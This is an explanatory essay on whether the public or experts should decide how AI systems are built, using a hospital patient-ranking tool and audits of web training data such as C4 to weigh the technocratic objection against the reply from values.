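# Should Non-Experts Have a Say in AI Decisions? The Technocratic Objection and the Reply from Values

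## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help banks judge borrowers, select much of what people see online and answer questions about medicine and politics. People disagree about who should decide how these systems work. The technocratic objection is the argument that these decisions need technical knowledge most people lack, so experts should make them instead of the public. The reply from values is that many of these decisions, such as which data a system learns from and what goal it pursues, also depend on judgments about what is good, fair or important, which technical knowledge does not settle.

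### The exchange

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues for giving the public formal power over some AI decisions, and offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over. Its appendix responds to a series of objections, and in a few lines states and answers the one it calls the technocratic critique: "Why should non-experts make decisions on technical matters?" The worry is that because AI is complex and hard to understand, a democratic process would let people make poor decisions about things they do not grasp.

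Ovadya and colleagues make three points in reply. They concede that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as nobody wants a person without medical training to diagnose them. They then argue that many decisions about AI, from collecting data to specifying goals, "are or can be highly value-laden". Finally, they defend the competence of non-experts by pointing to citizens' assemblies, which are groups of ordinary people, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before giving a judgment. In their account, such assemblies have reached informed decisions on problems of similar complexity, with teaching and expert advice to make up for what the members did not know at the start.

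A reader can accept some of the three moves and reject others. For example, someone could agree that the choice of data is full of value judgments and still think that an assembly would choose badly. Someone could also think that assemblies handle hard technical material well, which would make the concession larger than necessary. The phrase "are or can be" covers both a strong claim about what is usually true of AI decisions and a much weaker one about what is sometimes true. The medical comparison covers diagnosis but leaves out the choice of treatment, which doctor and patient make together and in which the patient's own priorities count.

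*The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems in streets and other public spaces, offers a recent version of the reply. It lists "citizens lack expertise" among the standard objections to public participation, and answers that residents need power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks but need not set technical parameters. Experts then work within the limits residents have set. This goes further than Ovadya and colleagues, who say in four sentences that some decisions are unsuitable for experts alone but do not say who sets the limits for whom.

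*The urban right to AI* lists two objections besides the one about expertise: participation costs too much, and organised interests can capture it. Ovadya and colleagues add that busy people may not want to take part. These difficulties are real but separate from the objection about expertise, since a critic could think the public perfectly competent and still find an assembly too slow or too easy to manipulate.

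### How people build an AI system

Following one system from start to finish shows where the disputed decisions fall. Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra care for chronically ill patients, with specially trained nurses and additional primary-care visits, like those that Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes. The programme has fewer places than patients who might benefit, so the hospital wants software that ranks patients. Such tools are widely used. The one that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined ranks patients by the predicted cost of their care rather than by how ill they are.

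Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual life cycle of such a predictive tool, beginning with the collection of data. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, start earlier, with the question of whether a tool could work at all and the translation of a real problem into something to predict. For the hospital, the steps run roughly like this:

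1. Managers decide to use a ranking tool and say what it is for. They might want to reach the sickest patients, prevent emergency admissions or reduce spending.
2. The team gathers training data, the examples from which the model learns. Here these are records of past patients, and someone chooses which clinics, which years and which facts about each patient to include. People who seldom see a doctor leave few records.
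3. The team picks a label, the quantity that the model will learn to predict. No record contains "need for extra care", so the team uses something that the records do contain, such as cost, nights in hospital or the number of chronic conditions. A measurable stand-in of this kind is a proxy. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests standing in for crime and prescriptions of pain medication standing in for pain.
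4. The team sets the objective, which is what the system is built to pursue. For the hospital it is a formula that penalises wrong predictions of the label. The team also picks a yardstick for comparing versions of the model, which could be overall accuracy or the share of seriously ill patients whom the model misses.
5. Engineers train the model. A computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the examples, and the engineers check the result on records that they held back.
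6. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which a patient gets a place or a doctor takes a closer look.
7. The hospital releases the tool to its staff, decides whether a doctor may overrule a score, and watches whether the tool still works as the patients change.

Much of step 5 is engineering, and few people would want a vote on it. The other steps are harder to classify, and even people with training can get them wrong. Black and colleagues report a classroom exercise with 37 students on a graduate course, who had all taken at least one class in machine learning. The students had half an hour to turn a social problem into a prediction task and trace the harm that might follow. In the group that worked on organ transplants, some members described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. Past records can only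 show the second. The hospital in the example could make the same mistake. If the label is "admitted to the programme in earlier years", the model learns whom doctors used to admit, which may not be whom they ought to admit.

A short exercise with students is weak evidence about how professionals work. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. The team's definition of its problem changed through negotiation, and the people involved rarely thought explicitly about what ought to be the case as they worked it out. This was only one team at one company, but if it is at all typical, people can build value judgments into a system without noticing.

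General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, go through a longer process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, divides it into six stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of data, filtering out some harmful material and trying to balance topics and sources. They train a base model on this data, then refine its behaviour in a further round of training, usually called post-training. This often uses preference data, which records people's judgements about which of several answers is better, and the training rewards the model for answers of the preferred kind. Developers then combine the model with other software, including filters that block certain requests or answers. Finally, they release the system and keep updating it based on how people use it.

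Many developers also write a behaviour document describing how the model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that talks to patients about the programme. Should it tell patients who missed a place what their score was? Should it mention that they can appeal? The answers could come from a behaviour document, from the judgments of the people who rate sample answers, or from both. Outsiders would often have trouble finding out which, because the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

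### Facts, values and two kinds of expert

A choice is value-laden if the facts alone do not settle it, because it also depends on what someone judges good, fair or important. The hospital can use its data to find out which label best predicts emergency admissions next year, but no amount of data will settle whether places should go to the patients who are most ill or to those whom extra care would help most. The hospital would still want to know how often the two groups overlap, since they may overlap so much that the choice hardly affects anyone. A value-laden choice can therefore require a good deal of technical knowledge, which is one reason the dispute is difficult.

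Researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, use a related division. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical question of how to encode values or principles in a system, so that it reliably does what it should, from the normative question of which values or principles, if any, to encode. In the hospital's case, deciding that the sickest patients come first is normative work, and getting the software to put them first is technical work.

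Gabriel ties the boundary between the two to philosophy's old distinction between facts and values. Nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what does happen, including what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken. So a developer cannot avoid the normative question by training a model on a large record of human choices. Someone still has to decide whose choices to include, and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

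Technical and value questions are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of alignment research, calls the division convenient for narrowing the scope of a research paper but warns that it hides how the two sides affect each other. Gabriel himself doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add whatever values people like later. For now, the distinction is useful for sorting claims, whether or not the work can be divided the same way.

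Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish techniques for putting values into an AI system from procedures for choosing those values. Training on preference data is a technique, though it can look like a democratic procedure because it uses data from large numbers of people. Both preference data and a written list of principles can come from a panel of ethicists or from the people whom the system will affect, so the choice of technique doesn't determine who chooses the values.

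Steingrüber and Baum contrast a democratic answer to that question, in which the affected people determine the values, with an epistocratic one, which draws on philosophical theories or defers to people with expertise in ethics. Epistocracy means rule by those who know more. It brings in a second kind of expert, because the technocratic objection is usually about engineers. Someone could agree that engineers know nothing special about fairness between patients and still conclude that the hospital should ask a medical ethicist, which would leave patients with no more say than before.

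Legitimacy is the moral entitlement to hold power over others. Using power well does not confer it, so a hospital manager could set excellent priorities for the programme and still lack the standing to set them alone. Being believed to have this entitlement is also different from having it, but *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, defines legitimacy as "a state of acceptance" that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered. A survey of patients could show that the manager's authority is legitimate in that sense, but not in the moral sense, since the patients might be deferring to someone who had no right to decide.

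### Access to AI and a share in governing it

Technology companies often talk of "democratising AI", a phrase that Seger and colleagues find has four meanings. Democratising use means letting more people use AI tools, as Stability AI promised with its image generator Stable Diffusion. Democratising development means helping more people build AI; over 1,000 volunteers, for instance, worked on the language model BLOOM. Democratising profits means spreading the money, through taxes or through a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance, the meaning at issue in this dispute, means spreading influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share AI. Seger and colleagues describe the first three as matters of access, and hold that the word "democratic" has its moral weight only when applied to governance.

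Giving more people access to AI can conflict with giving the public a say in how it is governed. Drug-discovery software is useful to a fairly small group of researchers, but others could use it to discover new toxins. If the public preferred to restrict such software, respecting that preference would reduce access. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues make the same point in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* with a 1950s toy, the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, which gave children real uranium. Few people now regret the rules that ended this kind of access. Acosta-Navas and colleagues see democracy as essentially a fair, free and equal way of deciding matters of public concern.

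The hospital software's maker could give every clinic in the country a free copy without changing who chooses the label. A panel of patients could also choose the label without ever opening the program. The technocratic objection applies to the panel but not to the free copies, since people can use a tool competently without understanding how to build one. The dispute is about governance, in which patients might give advice, hold a veto or make the final decision. An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to the others.

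### What each side has to show

In the hospital example, defenders of the technocratic objection must show that a good choice of label or threshold depends on knowledge that patients lack, and that briefings and advice cannot supply enough of it in a reasonable time. Showing that machine learning is difficult is not enough. They also need a further argument that knowing what will follow from each option gives engineers the authority to choose between them, since engineers with that knowledge might be indispensable as advisers without being the ones who should decide.

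Defenders of the reply from values must identify particular decisions and show that the facts leave them open in ways that matter to somebody. Saying that values are everywhere is not enough, because the objector can agree and still say that the important work is technical. Defenders must also explain why the open part belongs to the public rather than to ethicists, doctors, elected officials or the company's owners. And if facts and values are hard to separate in most real decisions, the concession that experts should settle technical matters becomes awkward, because either lay people would have to judge both together or someone would have to show how to separate them.

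The point about competence needs separate evidence. Ovadya and colleagues base it on citizens' assemblies that dealt with problems of similar complexity. Someone has to check whether those problems resembled choosing a training label or setting rules for a chatbot, and whether the members understood what they decided.

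## Why leave AI decisions to experts?

Written out in steps, the technocratic objection runs as follows:

1. Judging a decision about an AI system takes technical knowledge.
2. Most people lack this knowledge and cannot gain it cheaply.
3. Decisions belong to the people who are best able to judge them.
4. So technical experts should make the decisions about AI.

Anyone who accepts the three premises can hardly reject the conclusion, so opponents have to reject a premise. They do not all reject the same one.

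### The case for each premise

The hospital's software shows why judging an AI system takes technical knowledge. Suppose that 500 of the hospital's 10,000 chronically ill patients will need emergency care next year, and that the software flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500. It then flags 450 patients who will need emergency care and 950 who will not, so about two flags in three are false alarms. A manager who cannot do this sum could easily assume that most flagged patients are in danger, and might set a threshold that fills the programme with people who don't need it.

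A statistician could explain the sum in ten minutes, though, and judging a system usually takes less knowledge than building one. Defenders of the objection can answer that one lesson is never enough, because the manager would also have to learn about missing records and how a model becomes less accurate as patients change, then start again with the next system. Most people also have little reason to make the effort, since one vote among millions hardly ever changes a result. This explains well why voters know little, but it applies much less to someone who sits on a panel of fifty and has paid time to study a single question. Ovadya and colleagues rely on panels of this kind when they say that non-experts can learn enough.

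A group can also judge better than its members. Steingrüber and Baum mention this "wisdom of crowds" as one possible defence of letting the public decide how to align AI. The best-known version is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, more often than a single expert who is right 90% of the time. But if each person's chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes independence, and people who all read the same news or hear the same briefing do not judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum hold that anyone who uses this defence, even with weaker assumptions, must show that those assumptions hold for AI alignment.

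The premise that the best judges should make decisions is most attractive where mistakes harm other people, as a surgeon's do. Many defenders of democracy accept something close to it. If they argue that public control would leave people better off, they have agreed to compare deciders by their results, and experts could get better results. Steingrüber and Baum say that these defenders would have to deal with cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests, and give Brexit, Trump and the climate crisis as examples. These cases are less clear than a surgeon's error, because calling such a vote a mistake already assumes some view of the voters' interests.

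Defenders of the reply from values challenge the first premise by saying that technical knowledge is not enough to judge a decision such as the hospital's choice of label. *The urban right to AI* also narrows the conclusion by making experts in high-stakes settings advisers to residents, who hold the authority. People can also oppose wide participation without relying on any of these premises. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, gives five objections to it, the first being that the case for it is weak.

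It is also unclear who the experts are. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that people should give much less weight to opinions on AI risk from public intellectuals with no formal training in the area. It applies the same standard to distinguished AI researchers, because expertise in developing AI is not expertise in making it safe. On this view, an objector cannot leave every decision to the engineers who built the system. In the hospital, the engineers know how the model learned, but a nurse may know far more about which patients cope badly at home, and an epidemiologist may know far more about why some clinics have sparse records.

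### Plato, Dahl and Brennan

The argument for leaving decisions to experts is much older than AI. In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None has learned navigation, and they deny that anyone can teach it. They get control by persuading or drugging the owner, and they dismiss the one person who studies the seasons, winds and stars as a useless stargazer. Plato thinks ruling is a craft like navigation, and that cities make no use of the people who have mastered it.

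A navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers decide which port they want to reach. Plato's answer is that his philosopher rulers study for decades until they know what is good, so they know the destination as well as the route. Modern technocrats seldom claim to know what is good. Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, traces their outlook back to Plato's philosopher kings, but defines technocracy as leaving most of government to experts trained in formal methods for optimising social outcomes. Such training teaches how to achieve a goal, so an engineer who borrows Plato's ship analogy without his theory of the good can argue that experts should decide how to pursue society's goals, but not that they should choose them.

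The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by specially qualified people "guardianship" and regarded it as democracy's most serious rival. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he tested it on a case that strongly favors it. Nuclear strategy is technical, much of the information is secret, a mistake could kill millions, and a small circle of officials and specialists had long made the decisions. Dahl replied that qualified rulers would also need moral understanding and the will to act on it, which an education in physics or strategy does not supply. Whether a country may threaten to destroy cities to deter an attack is a moral question. Choices between strategies also tend to involve weighing a likely small loss against an unlikely catastrophe, and no technical specialism teaches how much risk a population should accept.

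Dahl did not object to delegation, in which citizens give a task to specialists and can later take it back, much as a patient can change doctors. Under guardianship, citizens lose the power to take it back. The technocratic conclusion that "experts should decide" could describe either arrangement, and the premises about knowledge support delegation at least as well as guardianship. Dahl also thought that ordinary people could do more of the work themselves. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, picked at random, who would study one issue for up to a year and then announce their judgment.

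The philosopher Jason Brennan gives a different argument for expert rule in *Against Democracy* (2016). He asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant while ignoring the evidence or failing to understand it. The defendant seems to have a right not to go to prison on that verdict. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is presumed unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He argues that democratic elections often violate this principle because many voters know very little about politics.

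Brennan's version needs only the premise that incompetent people are not entitled to impose their decisions on others, which is weaker than the claim that experts are entitled to rule. This helps him answer David Estlund's objection that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. A hospital patient could likewise argue that a panel that misunderstands false alarms is not entitled to set the threshold.

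The patient could say the same to the engineers. If they choose a label without asking who is missing from the records, they too have made an incompetent decision that may badly affect someone's health. Passi's fieldwork with a data science team suggests this worry is realistic. Brennan's own example, the jury, also favours experts less than it seems to, because jurors are lay people and the remedy for a careless jury is usually a better trial, with clear evidence and instructions, rather than a jury of lawyers. His doubts about voters don't show that a panel hearing evidence on one decision must fail the test.

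### Complexity, speed and secrecy

People who apply the objection to AI often start with complexity. Large models have enormous numbers of internal settings, and nobody can tell from these what a model will do. But even people who understand the principles of machine learning often cannot predict what advanced models will produce, as Sætra notes in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). Engineers do know how to test a model and interpret the results, which gives them a considerable advantage over the public. Bridge engineers have a larger advantage, because they can usually calculate in advance whether a bridge will stand.

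Another argument is that only large technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to beat non-democratic rivals in an AI arms race, so letting them decide alone is justified. In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says many people accept this reasoning. Zimmermann rejects it and wants journalists and activists to question whether there has to be a race at all. *Creating certainty where there is none* makes the related argument that public talk about AI relies on assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention.

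Even if the race is real, it is only a reason to let someone act quickly, and it does not make the companies better judges. A fire brigade acts quickly under rules and budgets that other people set beforehand. A hospital could let engineers switch off a faulty tool at once and still let patients decide what the tool is for. The argument from speed is harder to answer when the technology changes faster than the public can revise its instructions. If an assembly wrote rules for a chatbot that only answers questions, and the company then lets the chatbot book appointments and send messages, someone, probably a company employee, has to decide what the old rules imply before the assembly can meet again.

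The argument from secrecy is closest to Dahl's nuclear case. Judging some decisions may require information that can't be safely published because it would help people cause serious harm, so only insiders can judge them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) considers the nuclear comparison, in which large AI systems are the nuclear power of the digital world and only powerful central bodies can control and operate them. It also quotes OpenAI's view that everyone should benefit from AI but that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

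That remark is about publishing research, and a company could keep its research secret while letting other people set its objectives. Seger and colleagues draw a similar line between access and governance. A panel that decides how cautious a chatbot should be about toxic chemicals needs to know roughly how much the chatbot would help a poisoner and how many honest chemists it would turn away, but it doesn't need the recipes. When even these rough estimates are sensitive, a small panel could hear them in confidence. The rest of the public would then have to trust the panel without seeing what persuaded it, which is a real loss, but they would have to trust the company's experts in the same way.

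### How much does a person need to know?

In *Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) argues that deploying AI is a political act and that the public should control it. She uses the term "AI exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is uniquely complex, so ordinary citizens cannot form opinions about it. People usually form opinions on other policy issues without technical expertise. For example, many voters have views on energy policy but could not design a reactor.

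She proposes asking for competence instead of deep expertise. A competent person can reason about trade-offs, question the values behind a choice and assess its effects on society without being able to build the next generation of systems. In her experience of teaching AI ethics, students from many subjects arrive feeling that they do not know enough, but within a few weeks they can discuss algorithmic bias, privacy and explainability. They also learn that expressing a goal in mathematical terms favours some values over others, for example when a designer must choose between equal opportunity and equal outcomes for different groups.

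Zimmermann answers the first two premises directly by claiming that people need less knowledge than the objection assumes and can gain it in weeks. The evidence is thin, because university students who choose a course are more motivated and more used to studying than a random sample of adults, and here their own teacher is judging their progress. Discussing bias well is also easier than deciding where the hospital's threshold should go. But the distinction doesn't depend on the classroom evidence. A defender of the technocratic objection has to say exactly what a decider must know, and "as much as an AI engineer" is implausible for most decisions about AI.

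Some decisions depend on facts that have little to do with how a model works. Zimmermann gives the example of police software from the American company Palantir, which several German states use under names such as HessenData and VeRA. She thinks there has been too little informed debate about whether citizens want a foreign company in their core security infrastructure, whether the software may infringe fundamental rights, and whether there are alternatives. To discuss these questions, citizens need to know that the contract exists and what the police can do with the software, but not how it searches a database. For a debate about rights, somebody would also need to explain what the searches can reveal.

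Zimmermann also considers the wider worry that democracies decide badly. Voters are open to misinformation, they move slowly and sometimes change course without warning, and they may ignore scientific advice. She accepts all this but replies that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. She would rather repair the organizations that inform the public, such as newsrooms and activist groups. Some object that most people do not understand AI systems, and she answers that treating this as permanent helps make it permanent, because a passive public leaves power with those who already hold it. She presents her claim that corporate control is worse more as a conviction than as a result, and it may well be true for some decisions about AI and false for others.

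In an earlier essay, Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim called for all members of society to oversee AI, according to the Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay*. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight "traps", arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. The researchers accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, and claim only that people should not dismiss it too early or for bad reasons.

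### Letting machines make policy

Sætra defends a more radical kind of technocracy, in which AI itself makes government policy. The technocratic objection favours leaving decisions to people who understand AI, but the reasoning is similar. Sætra argues that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to identify those values. Governments should then carry out whichever policies do best by that standard. He assumes that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, economics and social policy. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this, and wrote that readers could consider the paper void unless and until some system can.

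He tests the argument with a thought experiment about a "magical decision box". A society discovers a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns decisions. It clearly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests and has no known major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it.

Sætra considers five reasons to refuse. The first two are that people may need political activity to live well, and that they may not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. He replies that few people take an active part in politics now. Some also think computers should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing, but he replies that such a ban would rule out even brake assistance in cars. The box's reasoning is opaque, but he thinks people can judge the box by its results, as politicians do with expert advice they cannot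 fully follow. Finally, it is unclear who would answer for the box's mistakes. He suggests a human council to supervise the machines, or legal responsibility for their makers.

On legitimacy, Sætra argues that humans would keep the power to decide society's fundamental values and goals through a democratic process, because technocrats "are not political or moral experts". He even hopes that politics would become easier to join once it dealt only with values. He mentions WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food, and reports that it made the service more efficient and that people thought the outcome was fairer. So Sætra, in one of the most explicit defences of AI technocracy, agrees with the reply from values about who should set the goals. He disagrees with it about how much remains to be decided once the goals are set.

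Sætra's own examples suggest that quite a lot remains. He says an AI could adjust traffic lights and speed limits if the objective is to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. But these aims often conflict, so someone must specify how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one injury. A public debate about fundamental values might produce a goal as general as "traffic flow and safety", which leaves that figure open. He also writes that technical issues are political, and that putting AI in power means, in a sense, putting its makers in power, most of whom have clear profit goals. He concludes that a man-made system, unlike the magical box, needs robust supervision.

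Another problem with checking the system only by its results, which Weyl raises about technocracy in general, is that a disaster has to happen before anyone reconsiders the design. He thinks experts' formal models always leave something out, and that what they leave out tends to reflect the narrow experience of the people who built them. His examples include Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, which its designers made impressive from above but which was congested and yet had deserted open spaces. He also cites the mid-twentieth-century economists who used past links between inflation and employment to steer the economy, until high inflation and high unemployment occurred together in the 1970s. These cases show a kind of error that more expertise of the same sort would probably not have caught. But Weyl picked them because they went wrong, so they can't show how often expert rule fails or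 whether elected amateurs do better.

Sætra's proposal would let AI form policy under human values. *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020) gives AI a smaller role, borrowing a principle from software design that separates what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. It argues that AI may help to run the low-level machinery of government but has no legitimate role in defining policy. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra has since argued that if human involvement in politics matters, people may need new and stronger defences of it, and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

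### Experts on values

A bolder technocrat can reject Sætra's concession and say that there are experts on values too. Riesen and Boespflug argued in 2025 for anchoring AI in moral expertise. This is a form of the epistocratic answer that Steingrüber and Baum describe, and it is close to Plato's view. The reply from values does not work against this version, because the technocrat's first premise becomes "judging which patients should come first takes moral knowledge" and the rest of the argument stays the same.

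The new premise has some merit. A medical ethicist has probably spent years on questions like the hospital's, and knows arguments that a newcomer would miss. For example, a rule that favours patients who would benefit most can work against disabled people, if their other conditions limit how much the programme helps them. Someone who has thought about many such cases is also more likely to notice when a principle that sounds fair leads to results that its supporters would reject. It would be odd if this practice did nothing to improve a person's moral judgment.

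Moral experts, however, are much harder to identify than technical ones. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can score an ethicist's past judgments without first deciding which moral answers were right, and that is usually the matter in dispute. Ethicists also disagree about basic principles. If one would prioritize the sickest patients and another would prioritize those who would benefit most, a manager who chooses which ethicist to follow has in effect chosen the policy, and the manager's own preference then looks like expert judgment.

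Defenders of moral expertise could make a more modest and more convincing proposal, which is to appoint a varied group of ethicists and use only the conclusions they share. Ethicists who disagree about the sickest patients may still agree that a label is unacceptable if it overlooks people who cannot afford to see a doctor. Their agreement would be good evidence that the hospital should avoid such a label, although the hospital would still have to choose among the acceptable ones.

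## What value judgments go into training data?

Ovadya and colleagues give the choice of data as their first example of a value-laden decision, citing M. C. Elish and danah boyd, who study technology in its social setting. Elish and boyd, in *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), criticise the supposed magic of these systems and urge the people who build them to recognise that "all knowledge work is situated practice", meaning that somebody always does it from a particular position. In a blunter short essay for New America, *Don't Believe Every AI You See* (2018), they wrote that AI technologies are "never neutral and always encode specific social values", and that datasets are not objective pictures of reality.

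One of Elish and Boyd's examples comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who searched for her own name on Google and saw advertisements hinting at an arrest record that she did not have. She then tried names that Black and white parents commonly give their babies, and only the characteristically Black names brought up such advertisements. Elish and Boyd explain that Google's system had learned from the clicks of earlier users, so the prejudice of some users affected the advertisements that everyone saw.

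The case shows that a system can pick up a prejudice from data even if nobody at the company intended it, but not that collecting the clicks required a value judgment. Designers face that judgment once they know about the pattern and must decide whether to correct it. One case also can't establish a claim that uses "never" and "always", and this one doesn't show how much a different choice of data would have changed the results. Studies of particular datasets give better evidence because they compare what developers kept with what they threw away.

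### Collecting text from the web

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a collection of English web pages that developers used to train several large language models of the time. C4 is old for the field, but it gave outsiders a rare chance to examine training data because the developers of similar collections had kept theirs private. C4's makers started with an April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web.

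Google's patent archive supplied more text than any other website, and some of its patents had been machine-translated into English. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a rough guide to where an author lives, since many websites are hosted abroad, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

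These figures are facts, and researchers could also measure how well a model trained on C4 handles Nigerian English, but they can't measure how well it should. Somebody has to decide whether to spend time and money finding more Nigerian text. The developer might want the collection to represent the world's English speakers, the people who write online, or the company's likely customers, and a web crawl doesn't show which to choose.

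The mix of sources also affects what a model can learn about groups of people. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering system that other researchers had built on a model trained on C4. When questions forced a choice between two ethnicities, the system tended to link "Jewish" with good things and "Arab" with bad ones. They then counted emotionally charged words in the C4 paragraphs that mentioned each group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. A developer who changed the balance of news outlets would therefore change the associations available for the model to learn. Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown that the text caused the system's answers, which would require changing the text and training the model again.

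### Deciding what to throw away

The makers of the C4 dataset kept only 11% of the English text in a Common Crawl snapshot, reducing it from about 1.4 trillion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. Some filters removed lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Another removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting rude phrases.

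That blocklist removed about 30 million pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also used software to estimate the dialect of each page. By these estimates, the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so it may have classed some pages as African American English because they contained words on the blocklist, which would exaggerate the gap.

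Developers can count the medical pages a blocklist removes, but deciding how many are worth losing to keep out one page of pornography is a value judgment. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly for people in the affected minorities, though they did not train models to check. A patient who asked the hospital's chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection could also get a worse answer if the developers had removed most pages that named the relevant parts of the body.

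But some of this loss came from a crude filter rather than from anyone's values. A better filter could tell a clinic's advice page from a pornographic one, and hardly anyone would object to using it. The technocratic objection is right that more technical skill makes the trade-off smaller here and leaves people with different values less to argue about. A better filter still needs examples of what to remove, though, and people disagree about whether a sexually explicit novel or an insulting political joke should be one of them.

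Developers also filter for "quality", which sounds more technical than filtering for offence. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The filter gives higher scores to web pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When the researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average.

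Each of these effects was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a one percentage point rise in a newspaper's average score, and all the measured school and area features together explained about 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject matter made more difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pupils' wealth therefore explains only part of the difference in scores. The filter scored text by its likeness to a few admired sources, and people with certain backgrounds and interests write more like those sources than others do.

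The scores also had little to do with some ordinary meanings of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. A developer could reasonably answer that the filter was meant to produce a model that works better, not to select for truth or literary merit. Researchers can test that defence by training models on differently filtered text. Gururangan and colleagues cite one such test, which found that aggressive use of this filter made models worse at their tasks. But the result of any such test depends on which tasks researchers choose. A filter that helps a model summarise news might not help it understand a teenager who writes informally about feeling ill.

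*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) reviews several 2025 studies in which researchers filtered the text for a model's first round of training or added safeguards at that stage. Both methods made models harder to misuse, and one group argued that later training is less effective because the model must unlearn what it has already absorbed. This makes the early choice of text more important, since a company that finds a missing perspective or a dangerous topic late in development may not be able to fix the problem easily.

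### Merging labels when raters disagree

Many systems learn from labels that people attach to examples, such as "abusive" or "not abusive" for a comment on a website. Suppose a company asks 100 people whether a comment is abusive. Among the 80 people from one group, 20 (25%) say it is. Among the 20 from another group, perhaps the one the comment is about, 16 (80%) say it is. The company wants a single label, and it can get one in several ways.

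| Rule for merging the answers | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 100 people equally | 36% say abusive | Not abusive |
| Give each group equal weight | 52.5% say abusive | Abusive |
| Defer to the smaller group | 80% say abusive | Abusive |

The raters' answers are the same in every row, and nobody has miscounted them. If the company merges thousands of labels by the first rule, its software will learn to leave comments like this one on the website, but if it uses either of the other rules, the software will learn to flag them.

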